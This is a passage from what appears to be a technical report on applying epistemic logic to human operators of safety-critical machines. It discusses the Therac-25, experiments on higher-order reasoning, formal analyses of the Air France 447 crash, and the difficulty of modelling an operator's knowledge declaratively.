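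Recognising an overdose after it has begun would be too late for the patient anyway. The two runs also look alike just before treatment, when both screens show modified data and "ready". Moses and Shamo argue that soundness fails here because the operator's explicit knowledge includes "the device is ready to treat", which is false in r, where the machine has not processed her edit. An analyst could restore soundness by assuming that she treats "ready" only as a word on the screen. The design would still be inadequate because she would have no way to recognise the bad run.

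Moses and Shamo prove the impossibility result for an operator whose local state contains only what the screen currently shows, not for one with a perfect memory. In r′ the machine finishes processing the original data before the edit, so the screen should already show "ready" when the operator begins to edit. In r she edits before "ready" has appeared. An operator who knew about the flaw and remembered the order of events could therefore tell the runs apart and refuse to start the treatment. This would be a poor safeguard, because the patient's safety would depend on her noticing a small difference in timing while typing fast.

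### The repaired display

Moses and Shamo suggest a repair in which an edit would disable the machine and turn its ready indicator red. A new signal, data.ready, would appear only after the machine had processed the new data. They announce a proof that the modified system is satisfactory but only sketch the repair in their appendix.

The repair makes two changes, either of which would be enough for adequacy. Disabling the machine removes run r, because treatment can no longer start with an unprocessed edit, so no bad state remains for the operator to recognise. The signal alone would leave r possible but let the operator distinguish it from r′. If the machine treated a patient while data.ready was off, she could conclude from one simple rule that something was wrong. More importantly, she would see before starting the treatment that it was not yet safe.

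Both changes work only if some part of the machine reliably detects the edit. The original fault was that the machine missed the edit, so if the designers computed data.ready from the same faulty record, the signal would come on in run r too. The operator's keystroke therefore has to switch the signal off directly. Moses and Shamo also warn against adding an indicator for every fact an operator needs, and they leave to others the question of how best to display the information.

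Their analysis does not use nested knowledge, which this report adds to restate the fault. Let e stand for "the operator has edited the data". Just before treatment, K_h e is true in both runs because she made the edit herself. In r, the machine's local state is the same as if she had not edited the data, so K_a e is false. In r′, the machine has registered the edit, so K_a e is true. Her screen is the same in both runs, so she does not know whether the machine knows about her edit (neither K_h K_a e nor K_h ¬K_a e is true).

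In the icy road example, the driver could know that the car knew whether the road was icy without knowing whether it was. The Therac-25 operator, however, already knows e, so if she knows that the machine knows whether she has edited the data, she also knows that it knows she has. A working data.ready signal gives her this knowledge, K_h K_a e. The three-tier model can also represent this knowledge, since the conclusion of a rule may be any formula of the language. The rule would be that if she has edited the data and data.ready is on, she boundedly knows K_a e.

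### Awareness and algorithmic knowledge

An operator may also miss a conclusion because she has never thought about its subject. Awareness logic describes this limitation. It distinguishes implicit knowledge, I_h φ, which is knowledge in the possible-worlds sense, from explicit knowledge, E_h φ, which the operator can use. In the basic form of the logic, the operator explicitly knows φ if she implicitly knows φ and is aware of φ.

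In Kubono's version, an agent is aware of a formula if she is aware of all the basic propositions in it. A driver who has never thought about broken lamps is unaware of every formula that mentions them. She does not know whether her lamp is broken, and she does not explicitly know that she doesn't know. Negative introspection therefore holds only for what she is aware of, which fits people much better than the unrestricted law.

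However, such an agent still reasons perfectly within her own vocabulary. The tank operator is familiar with inflows, outflows and leaks, so in Kubono's logic she explicitly knows about the leak before she has added anything up. Moses and Shamo's model handles this case because an agent in it needs a rule as well as a vocabulary to reach a conclusion.

Kubono's logic also treats a person who is unaware of q as unable to distinguish two worlds that differ only in whether q is true. To evaluate what she explicitly knows, the logic considers all the worlds that she can reach by any chain of steps, each leading to a world that she cannot distinguish from the previous one for lack of either information or awareness. These include every world that she could not rule out from her information alone, so unawareness can only remove knowledge. Explicit knowledge is therefore always true and always implies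 possible-worlds knowledge, without the soundness conditions that Moses and Shamo need. However, the logic can describe ignorance but not error, such as the mistaken conclusion of a driver who takes a dark brake-fluid lamp as proof that her fluid is fine.

The main purpose of the 2024 logic is to model nested knowledge. When Alice reasons about what Bob knows, she relies on what she thinks Bob is aware of, and she may be wrong. Kubono therefore attaches a chain of agents to the knowledge operator. E_(b) φ means that b explicitly knows φ. E_(a,b) φ means that an imaginary b, who has the awareness that a attributes to b, explicitly knows φ. The formula E_(a) E_(a,b) φ then expresses "a explicitly knows that b explicitly knows φ". It implies E_(a,b) φ but not E_(b) φ, so it can be true when the real b does not explicitly know φ.

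In the worked example, two store owners, a and b, are each considering opening a new shop after poor harvests have raised the price of a product. Only a is aware of a possible wholesaler who would sell it at half the current price, but a wrongly believes that b is aware of the wholesaler too. If the wholesaler exists, both should expand. When a knows that it exists, a concludes that b can work out that a will open a shop. The b that a imagines could do this, but the real b is unaware of the wholesaler and cannot tell what a will decide.

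An operator could overrate a machine in the same way. Suppose a car's computer receives wheel-speed readings that would reveal ice, but its software has no variable for ice. A driver who sees the ice and assumes the software has such a variable is mistaken about the software, though she is right about the information that reaches the computer. In the Therac-25, by contrast, no information about the edit had reached the part of the machine that needed it, so even a machine with every relevant concept would not have known about the edit. Kubono's nested operators can represent an agent who overestimates another's awareness, but representing one who overestimates another's information still requires a separate belief operator.

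Algorithmic knowledge limits the agent's reasoning by specifying the procedure she uses. Moses and Shamo refer to work by Halpern, Moses and Vardi from 1994 for definitions that account for the computation required. The agent's local state includes an algorithm, and she knows φ if the algorithm outputs "yes" when given φ. Moses and Shamo's three steps amount to a very simple algorithm of this kind. A more elaborate one could add up outflows or perform several rounds of deduction, and the analyst could limit its running time. The analyst must then specify which algorithm the operator uses, but psychologists disagree about how people reason. Moses and Shamo avoid taking a side by assuming only that the operator reaches certain conclusions.

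### How many levels people manage

Neither awareness logic nor the one-round limit restricts how deeply a known formula may nest. An analyst could put K_a K_h K_a p into a single rule as easily as K_a p. Some theories need very deep nesting. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) describes a two-player game in which one player only has to use what she knows about the other's knowledge, and notes that longer versions require the players to have deeper knowledge of each other's rationality. Game theorists often assume that rationality is common knowledge. Verbrugge's *Logic in the Lab* (2013) objects that people often do not act as this assumption predicts, and that children and adults have trouble with second-order reasoning in games.

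Psychologists count these levels, or orders, from the reasoner's point of view. She uses first-order reasoning when she thinks about what someone else knows, and second-order reasoning when she thinks about what someone else knows about her own knowledge or a third person's. An operator therefore needs first-order reasoning to reach K_h K_a p and second-order reasoning to reach K_h K_a K_h p.

*Does Amy Know Ben Knows You Know Your Cards?* (Cedegao, Ham and Holliday, 2021) measured this ability with a card game called Aces and Eights. The pack has four aces and four eights. Each of three players receives two cards, which the other players can see but she cannot. The players take turns to announce whether they know their own cards. Each participant played ten games against two computer players, Amy and Ben, and knew that they never made mistakes. She won a game if all her announcements were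 correct.

Some games take only one level of reasoning. Suppose a participant sees that Amy has two aces and Ben has two eights. If the participant also had two aces, Ben would see all four aces and know that he had eights. When Ben announces that he does not know his cards, the participant can rule out having two aces.

Other games need a second level. Suppose the participant sees an ace and an eight in Amy's hand and two eights in Ben's, so she holds either two aces or one of each. Ben announces that he does not know his cards, the participant announces the same, and then Amy announces that she knows hers. If the participant has two aces, Amy can work out her hand. Amy cannot have two aces, because Ben would have seen four aces and known his cards, and she cannot have two eights, because the participant would have seen four eights and known hers. If the participant has one of each, Amy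 cannot yet tell. Amy's announcement therefore reveals that the participant has two aces, but the participant will notice only if she considers what Amy could learn from the earlier announcements.

Cedegao and colleagues recruited 306 people online and analysed data from 211 of them. Most of those excluded had failed attention checks, given answers that the rules made impossible or taken too long. The remaining participants won an average of 4.16 of their ten games. They did significantly better in games that required at most one level of reasoning than in games that required two, three or four, and their results did not differ significantly among these harder games.

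The researchers then fitted several models to the answers. The most successful started from epistemic logic, but limited how many levels beyond her own view a player could follow the others' uncertainty, and gave her only a certain probability of eliminating each possibility that an announcement had ruled out. It assigned more participants to level one than to any other level. The evidence for the limit is not conclusive. By one standard measure, the model fit clearly better than a version without the limit, but by another the difference was not significant. However, the version without the limit failed to reproduce the pattern of results across the levels. The random element matters for Moses and Shamo's model because a rule in that model works every time its premises appear, whereas participants in the card game often seem to have had a suitable line of reasoning available but not always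 carried it out.

Minculescu, Top and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do People Perform on Novel Logic Puzzles*, separated the orders more cleanly with variants of the "Cheryl's Birthday" puzzle. Cheryl gives Albert and Bernard a list of ten possible dates, then tells Albert only the month of her birthday and Bernard only the day. The participant must find the date from what the two say to each other. In the second-order version, the list is May 17 and 18, June 14, July 16 and 18, August 15, 16 and 17, and September 14 and 15. Albert says that he does not know the date, which rules out June because it has only one date. Bernard then says that he didn't know at first but does now. Ruling out June 14 helps him only if the day is the 14th, so the birthday is September 14.

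Of the 49 students who took part, 42 finished all eight puzzles, two of each order, within 45 minutes. The students could use pen and paper, and correct answers gave them a chance of a bonus.

| Order | What the friends reveal | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | Bernard knows the date | 82.1% | 131 s |
| second | Albert does not know; Bernard now does | 51.2% | 194 s |
| third | Albert knows that Bernard does not know; Bernard now does | 34.5% | 258 s |
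| fourth | Bernard knows that Albert knows that Bernard does not know; Albert now does | 2.4% | 262 s |

The fourth-order result was two correct answers out of 84. Guessing among the twelve options would have produced about seven, so the participants were probably making systematic errors rather than guessing, perhaps by solving a simpler puzzle than the one they were given. Minculescu and colleagues acknowledge that the higher-order puzzles also have more complicated dialogue and take more steps, so part of the decline may come from the load on working memory. They cite experiments in which people managed fourth-order reasoning when answering questions about stories or after training in a game, and a study in which step-by-step training improved second-order play. The percentages therefore describe performance on one kind of puzzle, not a fixed limit on human reasoning. The participants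 also were not trained operators working with a familiar machine, although they had minutes to think and no alarms to distract them.

The operator of the Therac-25 needed only first-order reasoning to know whether the machine knew about her edit. Most of the students managed this order in a puzzle, and a data.ready signal would have made it far easier than a puzzle. An interface that requires her to reach K_h K_a K_h p, such as one where she must work out whether the machine knows that she has seen its warning, demands the order of reasoning at which the students failed about half the time. Designers can avoid this by displaying the answer directly, as with the lamp that confirms the driver's button press in the icy-road example. Arthaud and Rinard's *Depth-bounded epistemic logic* (2023) builds such a limit into the logic by extending S5 to agents who can know formulas only up to a given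 depth of nesting. It does the same for public announcement logic, which describes how knowledge changes when everyone hears the same statement. An analyst could use such a logic to give the machine a greater depth than its operator.

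## False beliefs and the Air France 447 analyses

If the brake fluid is low and the warning lamp has failed, a driver who suspects the lamp will stop and check the reservoir, but a driver who is sure nothing is wrong will not. Neither knows that the fluid is low, so an analyst needs the belief operator B_h to explain why they act differently. The analyst also has to decide how belief and knowledge are connected, which is hard because a few principles that seem harmless individually make false belief impossible when combined.

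Several researchers have tested logics of belief on the loss of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French civil aviation accident investigator, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched from "normal law" to a version of "alternate law". These control laws are sets of rules by which the computers turn movements of the pilot's stick into movements of the aircraft. In normal law the computers prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, but the version of alternate law that applied here lacks this protection.

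The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up sharply, and within a minute the aircraft had climbed beyond the conditions in which it could keep flying. It stalled and hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling.

### How belief collapses into knowledge

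Let K and B stand for one pilot's knowledge and belief. Each of these four principles sounds reasonable:

- Knowledge implies belief: K p → B p.
- Confidence: B p → B K p. A pilot who believes p believes that he knows it.
- Consistency: B p → ¬B ¬p. He does not believe both p and its negation.
- Negative introspection: ¬K p → K ¬K p. If he does not know p, he knows that he does not.

Now suppose he believes p without knowing it. By negative introspection, he knows that he does not know p. Since knowledge implies belief, he also believes that he does not know p. But by confidence, he believes that he does know p. He therefore believes both K p and ¬K p, which violates consistency. The supposition was impossible, so

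B p → K p.

If a logic makes belief imply knowledge, a pilot in the model cannot have false beliefs, because nobody can know a falsehood. He cannot, for example, wrongly believe that his aircraft is in normal law. Since knowledge also implies belief, the operators B (belief) and K (knowledge) are equivalent.

One of the principles has to be dropped. If an analyst defines knowledge by local states, as Moses and Shamo do, negative introspection follows from the definition, so confidence is the natural one to drop. The driver who treats a dark lamp as proof that she has enough fluid then believes that she has enough, but also believes that she doesn't know whether she does. These beliefs are consistent, but they are a strange way to describe somebody who is sure of herself.

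*Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (Ahrenbach, 2017) keeps confidence but drops negative introspection for knowledge. A model with two situations shows that this leaves room for error. The aircraft is in normal law in situation N and in alternate law in situation A. The actual situation is A, but the pilot considers only N possible, so he believes that the aircraft is in normal law. Suppose that his information rules out neither situation in A, but would rule out A in N. He would then know in N that the aircraft was in normal law, but he does not know this in A. Because he considers only N possible, he believes in A that he knows the aircraft is in normal law. Both beliefs are false, and he does not know that he lacks this knowledge.

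The other three principles all hold in this model. Its drawback is that the analyst has to supply the "cannot rule out" relation herself, because she can't derive it from the displays as she could for the brake-fluid lamp. The relation holds in only one direction, since in A the pilot cannot rule out N, but in N he can rule out A. A relation derived from his local states would hold in both directions, because he cannot tell apart two situations that give him the same local state.

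### Dynamic Agent Safety Logic

Ahrenbach calls the system Dynamic Agent Safety Logic, or DASL. Its logic of knowledge keeps the axiom that nobody knows a falsehood but requires neither introspection law. Its logic of belief is the usual KD45. Three principles connect the two: the principle that knowledge implies belief, the confidence principle, and B p → K B p, meaning that a pilot who believes something knows that he believes it. The collapse proof does not use the last principle, so keeping it does no harm.

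The logic is "dynamic" because it has operators for actions as well as for states of mind. The formula [i, a]φ means that φ is true after agent i performs action a, and [i, a, S]φ means that φ is true after i performs a safely. Ahrenbach's full notation also includes an action structure, which records what the other agents can observe of the action. Each action has a precondition that must hold for it to happen and a stricter safety precondition that must hold for it to be safe. The formula ⟨i, a⟩φ is short for ¬[i, a]¬φ, and Ahrenbach uses ⟨i, a⟩true to state that i performs a.

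The axiom that carries the accident analysis is

⟨i, a⟩φ → B_i ⟨i, a, S⟩φ.

Ahrenbach assumes that a pilot performs an action only if he believes that he is performing it safely, and so only if he believes that its safety precondition is true. An observer of the controls, such as the flight computer, can therefore infer some of the pilot's beliefs from his actions. Ahrenbach regards the assumption as a weak form of the game-theoretic assumption that players are rational.

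This reading differs from the formula. Under Ahrenbach's definitions, ⟨i, a⟩true holds wherever the precondition of a holds, so it means that the pilot can perform the action, not that he does. In the accident model the precondition is a configuration of the instruments, so the axiom, taken literally, would give the pilot the same beliefs if he had never touched the stick. The argument also needs the fact that he pulled the stick, and it is easiest to follow with that fact written in as a premise.

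### From the nose-up inputs to a missing piece of knowledge

Ahrenbach models the moment just after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft is in alternate law, and the left and standby instruments show a very low airspeed. The flight recorder did not capture the reading on the right, so Ahrenbach assumes that it still showed cruising speed. The action is a hard nose-up input. Its safety precondition, s for short, is that the aircraft is in normal law and all the instruments agree on cruising speed. The inference then runs as follows:

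1. s is false, because the aircraft is in alternate law.
2. The pilot pulls the nose up hard.
3. B s: he believes that s is true, by the safety axiom.
4. ¬K s: he does not know s, because s is false.
5. B K s: he believes that he knows s, by confidence.
6. ¬K ¬K s: he does not know that he does not know s. If he did, he would also believe it, which would contradict step 5.

The pilot therefore lacks a piece of knowledge and is unaware of lacking it. An analyst who added negative introspection could derive K ¬K s from step 4, which contradicts step 6. No pilot in that logic could ever do anything unsafe, which is the same collapse in a cockpit setting.

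Ahrenbach checked the theorem in Coq, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated rules. He also proved a general version for any action whose safety precondition is false. The Coq check shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true of pilots. Some of the axioms are textbook rules of logic, such as the step from "p and q" to p, which Ahrenbach assumed instead of deriving.

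The same six steps fit other accidents. In 1992 the captain of Copa Airlines flight 201 had a faulty attitude indicator, which wrongly showed the aircraft banking to the left. He rolled it 80 degrees to the right and it went into a fatal dive, although a backup indicator was working. A pilot who thought he was banking left would roll right, so the captain's action suggests that he held this false belief, and the faulty instrument is independent evidence for it. The logic adds little to what investigators could already see, but nothing in the record contradicts it.

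Ahrenbach derives two requirements for a cockpit from these cases. "Unsafety delivery", ¬s → K ¬s, means that whenever an action's safety precondition is false, the pilot knows that it is false. "Safety negative introspection", ¬s → K ¬K s, requires only that the pilot know that he does not know the precondition to be true. A display that indicates it has no valid airspeed could satisfy this weaker requirement without showing the pilot his speed. Unsafety delivery is close to Moses and Shamo's adequacy condition, under which the operator recognises every bad state. Ahrenbach proposes a monitor that would watch for unsafe inputs, infer which readings the pilot has missed, and dim everything less important until he corrects the input.

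### What the BEA found

Ahrenbach writes that the only explanation for the nose-up inputs is that the pilot mistakenly believed the aircraft was in normal law, with its protection against stalling. The BEA's findings do not support the word "only". Its investigators examined the pilot's seat and ruled out, with reasonable certainty, that an awkward position had caused the inputs. They were left with several possible explanations:

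- the crew were concentrating on the aircraft's roll, its speed or the messages on their screen;
- surprise and stress led the pilot, more or less consciously, to start a climb that he had already wanted to make;
- the clear sky just above the cloud layer attracted him;
- trying to make sense of the situation took up all his mental capacity;
- turbulence hid from him how the aircraft was responding.

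None of these is a belief about the control law. Elsewhere the BEA suggests that a message giving a maximum speed but no minimum might have led the pilot to pull back more or less instinctively to avoid flying too fast. It does not conclude whether the inputs were deliberate, and says that nobody can determine what the pilot was trying to do with the aircraft's pitch.

The BEA does consider a mistaken belief in normal law when it discusses the other co-pilot. The first stall warning sounded within seconds of the disconnection, and he asked, "What is that?" If he thought the aircraft was still in normal law, the warning could have seemed irrelevant to him. This belief would explain why he dismissed the warning, but not why the pilot flying pulled the stick. The other co-pilot then read out the change to alternate law from the screen. Anyone who claims that the pilot flying continued to believe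 the aircraft was in normal law has to assume that he did not take this in, which is possible.

The other half of the safety precondition, that the airspeed readings agree, is harder to apply. In DASL a pilot who believes a conjunction believes both parts, so a pilot who pulls hard must believe that his airspeed readings agree. About ten seconds after the autopilot disconnected, both co-pilots said aloud that they had lost reliable speed information. Roughly half a minute later, with the stall warning sounding again, the pilot flying made another nose-up input. To apply the axiom to this input, an analyst would have to say that he believed in readings he had just described as bad. Ahrenbach's assumption about the right-hand display is also doubtful, since the BEA found that it showed a wrong speed for up to 61 seconds. The proof still holds, because alternate law alone makes s false.

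Ahrenbach's point about the display does not depend on any of this. The computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but the screen showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. The alternate law message indicated that protections were lost, although some remained, and did not specify which version of alternate law applied. The BEA criticises all of this, and a designer could act on the criticism without determining what either pilot believed.

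### Startle, slips and deliberate risk

The mismatch with the BEA's list comes from the safety axiom, which excludes most of the items on it. A startled pilot may pull back by reflex, without any belief about whether doing so is safe. A pilot busy correcting a roll may pull back without meaning to, which would be a slip. A pilot who fears that the aircraft is about to exceed its maximum speed may judge a steep climb dangerous and still prefer it. DASL cannot represent any of these cases, because in DASL performing an action always implies believing it is safe. Ahrenbach explicitly rules out deliberate risk by proving that a pilot who knows an action is unsafe does not perform it.

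The inference also rules out acting in doubt. Steps 3, 5 and 6 do not depend on s being false, so they apply to every action a pilot performs. They imply that a pilot who knows that he does not know whether a manoeuvre is safe will never carry it out. This rule is sensible for someone who can wait, but the crew of flight 447 could not. In their version of alternate law the stick controlled roll directly, so in turbulence someone had to keep correcting the roll by hand, with no reliable airspeed and no diagnosis, and leaving the stick alone would also have been a decision.

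The inference from the nose-up inputs to a false belief is therefore valid, but it depends almost entirely on the axiom. An analyst who assumes that pilots do unsafe things only by mistake will find a mistaken belief behind every unsafe input. A more defensible axiom would apply only to deliberate actions by a pilot who was not knowingly accepting a risk. Under that axiom, a hard nose-up input would show only that the pilot was mistaken about its safety, did not intend it, or thought the alternatives were worse.

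This matters less for Ahrenbach's proposed monitor than for an accident investigation. A monitor can act on a guess if acting on a wrong guess does no harm. A single alert tone sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the second stall warning, and removing distractions might have helped an overwhelmed pilot as much as a misinformed one. An investigator who reports the same guess as a finding could lead the airline to fix the wrong problem.

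### Degrees of belief

Primiero, Raimondi and Rungta (2014), in *Model checking degrees of belief in a system of agents*, start from the pilot's information instead of his actions. They compute his beliefs from the reachable states of a model, so nobody has to supply them. Chen, Primiero and colleagues, in *A Computationally Grounded, Weighted Doxastic Logic* (2016), extend the method and describe the accident model in detail. Their definition is:

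An agent's degree of belief in φ is the proportion of states where φ is true among all the states that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one.

When the brake-fluid lamp is dark, the driver cannot tell which of three cases she is in, and the fluid is sufficient in two of them. Her degree of belief that the fluid is sufficient is therefore 2/3. A degree of 1 is the same as knowledge.

This definition avoids the collapse by giving up confidence. If an analyst says that a pilot believes p when his degree of belief in p is above one half, knowledge still implies belief, the pilot still cannot believe both p and its negation, and negative introspection holds because knowledge depends on local states. But K p has the same truth value in all the states he cannot distinguish, so unless he knows p, his degree of belief that he knows it is zero. The model therefore cannot represent the pilot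 Ahrenbach set out to describe, who is certain and wrong.

The degrees also depend on how finely the analyst divides the states, because each state counts equally. Suppose she splits "lamp broken" into "bulb burnt out" and "wire loose". A dark lamp now fits five cases, and the fluid is sufficient in three, so the driver's degree of belief falls from 2/3 to 3/5 although nothing in the car has changed. Chen and colleagues also offer a version that weights states by the probability of reaching them. They could not use it for the accident because they started from a simulation by NASA's Ames Research Center that contains no failure rates.

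The model records the aircraft's real temperature, speed, vertical speed, altitude, attitude and thrust, each reduced to a few values. The pilot sees instrument readings, and these can be wrong if a sensor has failed. The stall warning never sounds without a stall, but it falls silent below 60 knots. Chen and colleagues started the simulation in normal cruise at 38,000 feet, made sensors fail in every possible combination and collected the states that resulted. Of some 200 million conceivable states, about 160,000 were reachable. They then checked the formula

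EF(actualStall ∧ B^Pilot_{<0.05} actualStall),

where EF means "in some reachable state". It is true if the aircraft can get into a stall while fewer than 5% of the states that fit the pilot's information are stalls.

The check took less than eight seconds and found 25 such states. The degree was below 1.5% in five of them, where ice has blocked the Pitot probes, the nose is up, and the aircraft is so slow that the stall warning has stopped. If the pilot now correctly lowers the nose, the aircraft speeds up and the warning starts again, as if he had caused the stall.

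This trap existed on the actual flight. The BEA explains that the computers discard the angle-of-attack measurements when the measured speed is below 60 knots, which silences the stall warning. It found that a clear nose-down input brought the warning back, and that at least twice the pilot appears to have responded by pulling up. Chen and colleagues suggest a visual indicator that would stay on when the sound stops, leaving fewer states that the pilot cannot tell apart. The BEA also lists the lack of a visual signal as a weakness of the warning.

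However, the trap occurred in the last part of the accident. Before that, the stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. In the model a warning always means a stall, so a pilot who hears one has a degree of belief of 1. He therefore counts as knowing about the stall throughout the period when the real crew failed to recognise it. The BEA thinks it was doubtless already too late to recover when the captain returned and heard the warning going on and off. Chen and colleagues say that they did not aim to represent the accident accurately, and their result is best read as a finding that the warning system can, in some conditions, give even a perfectly attentive pilot almost no sign of a stall. They also write that the BEA attributed the accident mainly to the pilot's inexperience, but the BEA itself concluded that the accident resulted from a succession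 of events, which it explains by training, the design of the warnings and poor feedback from earlier incidents, among other factors.

### One record of actions, 903 explanations

In *Catching cognitive biases in an erroneous decision making process*, Fouillard, Sabouret and colleagues show how much freedom an analyst would still have after trying to repair the safety axiom with more detail about what the pilot saw and which rules he had learned. Like Ahrenbach, they assume that the pilot's actions made sense given his beliefs, and reconstruct those beliefs from the actions.

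Their model of flight 447 has four steps, in which the pilot pulls the stick, pulls it again, pushes it and then pulls it once more. At each step he has observations, such as a stall alarm, vibration or an instruction from the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. He also has rules, such as "vibration means a stall", "an acceleration means the aircraft is flying too fast" and "pulling the stick cures excessive speed". The observations, rules and actions often contradict each other. The program restores consistency by deleting as little as possible, and each deletion represents something the pilot ignored or forgot. There is usually more than one way to do this, so a step can lead to several possibilities.

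The program found 903 complete scenarios for the same four actions. In one, the pilot first ignores the alarm and the rule that vibration means a stall, so he concludes that he is flying too fast. When pulling does not help, he drops the rule that it should help, and when the alarm returns he no longer connects it with a stall. In another, he ignores the vibration instead and never connects the alarm with a stall, as might happen to a pilot with little stall training. Some scenarios are absurd, such as one in which he forgets at the first step every rule for recognising a stall or excessive speed.

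Fouillard and colleagues pick out the plausible scenarios by looking for known cognitive biases, such as a preference for information that confirms existing beliefs. Some of the scenarios they select contain all the factors they take from the BEA's analysis. This is weak confirmation, because they sorted the scenarios by hand, using the patterns that correspond to the BEA's account. The number of scenarios is more informative, because it shows that four actions and a list of observations do not determine which belief lay behind each action, even if every action was rational in light of some belief.

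Many of the scenarios depend on a belief about excessive speed rather than about the control law, and the BEA has evidence for this as well. The pilot flying reduced thrust shortly before the second stall warning. Later he said that he had the impression of having speed, and he set the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. But after the warning began, he had selected full thrust and tried to keep the wings level, as a pilot does when he thinks a stall is near. The BEA presents a belief in excessive speed only as a possibility.

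A formal reconstruction can show whether a proposed explanation fits the record, and it can reveal explanations that the investigators had not considered. It can't show which of the fitting explanations is right, because the recorders captured stick movements and voices, and the deciding premise has to come from psychology or from further evidence. It is more informative about what the crew were in a position to know. According to the BEA, the strong vibration called buffet occurs on the A330 only when the aircraft is approaching a stall, but the co-pilots' theoretical training had also associated it with excessive speed. A perfect reasoner who knew the aircraft and could tell buffet from turbulence would have known from the vibration alone that a stall was near. In Moses and Shamo's terms, K_h was true and K̂_h was false. The crew lacked a rule that they could have been taught, whereas in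 the five silent states that Chen and colleagues found, better training would not have supplied the missing information and the cockpit had to change.

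## The difficulty of writing down an operator's knowledge declaratively

Applying a logic to flight 447 requires an account of what the pilot knew or believed. Ahrenbach wrote this account by hand, while Chen and colleagues computed it from a simulation. A declarative model, such as Ahrenbach's, states what the operator knows or believes without specifying how she came to know or believe it. An operational model is a procedure or state machine that an analyst can run step by step until it reaches a state that counts as knowing.

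For the brake-fluid lamp, a declarative model might state that whenever the lamp has been lit for five seconds, the driver knows that the fluid is low. An operational model might be a program that moves the driver's gaze between the road, the mirrors and the dashboard, stores the state of the lamp in her memory when she looks at it, and erases the memory after ten minutes. The statement covers every driver of whom it is true, whatever her habits, whereas the program describes only one driver. However, the program can be run to answer questions that its author never considered, such as whether she still remembers the lamp when she passes a garage.

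Wang and Pinto recommend declarative models, which describe an operator's capabilities without the mechanism behind them. Their reason is that tests and simulations cover a shrinking share of the possible situations as machines work in more kinds of environment. They also found that detailed simulations of human cognition are brittle and take a lot of effort to build. They do not explain why a declarative description of knowledge is so hard to write, but small examples can show why.

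### Choosing the local state

With the possible-worlds definition, an analyst does not list what the operator knows. The analyst decides what belongs in the operator's local state, and the operator's knowledge follows from that. This decision is also difficult. Suppose a control room has a pressure gauge on the back wall. If the analyst includes the gauge in the local state, the operator always knows the pressure, even with her back to the gauge. If the analyst leaves it out, the operator never knows the pressure, even while she is reading the gauge. A better model would include the direction of her gaze, but then the analyst needs a theory of where people look, which is part of an operational model.

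Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, asks what an autonomous vehicle has to perceive and know to succeed. A car approaching a pedestrian crossing must slow down for people who want to cross, regardless of their number or shirt colour. If saving time is also a goal, the number matters, because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour might be quicker. Rakow calls a combination of observations, knowledge and possible beliefs relevant if removing any part of it would make the vehicle do worse, and outlines an algorithm that finds such combinations.

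An analyst could use the same test to work out what an operator's local state must contain for her to do her job, and the answer would specify what the display and training must provide. Only observation of real operators can establish what her local state actually contains. An analyst who confuses the two will assume the operator has exactly the information she needs, so every design will pass.

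The machine's local state can be just as hard to choose. If the analyst defines a trained neural network's local state as everything the network receives, K_a describes the information available to the network. The network then "knows" about any ice that the camera image reveals, even if it never learned to detect ice. For K_a to describe what the network represents, the analyst would have to treat two images as the same local state whenever the network processes them alike, and would have to establish from the network's internal activity when that happens.

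### What she remembers and forgets

*Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (van der Meyden and Vardi, 2013) describes a switch with an unreliable lamp. The lamp is lit only when the switch is on, but it may be dark even then. At each step the operator can flip the switch or do nothing, and if she does nothing, a faulty timer may turn the switch off. She sees only the lamp. If she knows that the switch starts on, she can always know its position by flipping it at every step, because the timer then never acts and the position depends only on whether she has flipped the switch an even or an odd number of times.

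This works for an operator who keeps count. But repeating the single instruction "flip the switch" forever produces the same behaviour without any memory. This procedure has only one state, whether the switch is on or off. If the analyst defines the operator's knowledge by the state of the procedure, the operator never knows the switch's position. An observer who sees only her actions cannot tell whether she is keeping count. However, if somebody rang the control room to ask whether the switch was on, only an operator who had kept count could answer.

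Van der Meyden and Vardi make this a requirement by adding to the specification that, after each step, the agent must state exactly those facts it would know if it remembered everything. A procedure for the switch then needs at least two states, one for "on" and one for "off". In their example, a nuclear reactor's controller must keep the temperature down and also know when radiation is critical so that it can inform the operator, who would not be helped by a controller that only behaved as if it knew.

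Real operators remember some things and forget others, but it is hard to state in epistemic logic that someone has forgotten a single fact. Suppose an operator knows that pump 2 is shut down for repair. She also knows that a red tag hangs on a pump's control exactly when the pump is shut down, and that there is a red tag on the control of pump 2. To make her forget that the pump is shut down, the analyst can take every world she considers possible and add a copy in which the pump is running. The red tag is still on the control in the copy, so she no longer knows the connection between tags and repairs either. If the analyst wants to preserve that connection, the operator must also forget that the tag is there. She cannot remember both, because the logic assumes that she knows everything that follows from what she knows (logical omniscience), and she would infer that the pump is shut down.

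Wang and Pinto list "introspective forgetting" among the human characteristics that the standard logic fails to capture. An operator may remember being told something about pump 2 but not what it was. Negative introspection implies that she knows she does not know whether the pump is running, but not that she knows she used to know. To capture that, the model needs to represent her past knowledge as well as her present knowledge.

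Forgetting also affects what the machine knows about the driver. In the icy-road example, she pressed a button to confirm that she had seen the warning, so K_a K_h icy was true. If she can forget the warning after ten minutes and the car cannot detect this, the formula is false from then on, even if she still remembers. The car would then need a new confirmation from her.

### Saying that she knows nothing more

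Suppose an analyst describes the driver's knowledge with a list of formulas. The brake-fluid lamp is dark, so the list contains "she knows that the lamp is dark" and "she knows that the lamp is lit exactly when the fluid is low and the lamp works". The analyst cannot derive from these that the driver does not know whether the fluid is sufficient, because both are also true of a driver who has just opened the bonnet and checked the reservoir. The analyst could add the driver's ignorance by hand, but would have to do this for every fact the driver lacks and every combination of facts, such as "the fluid is sufficient or the lamp works".

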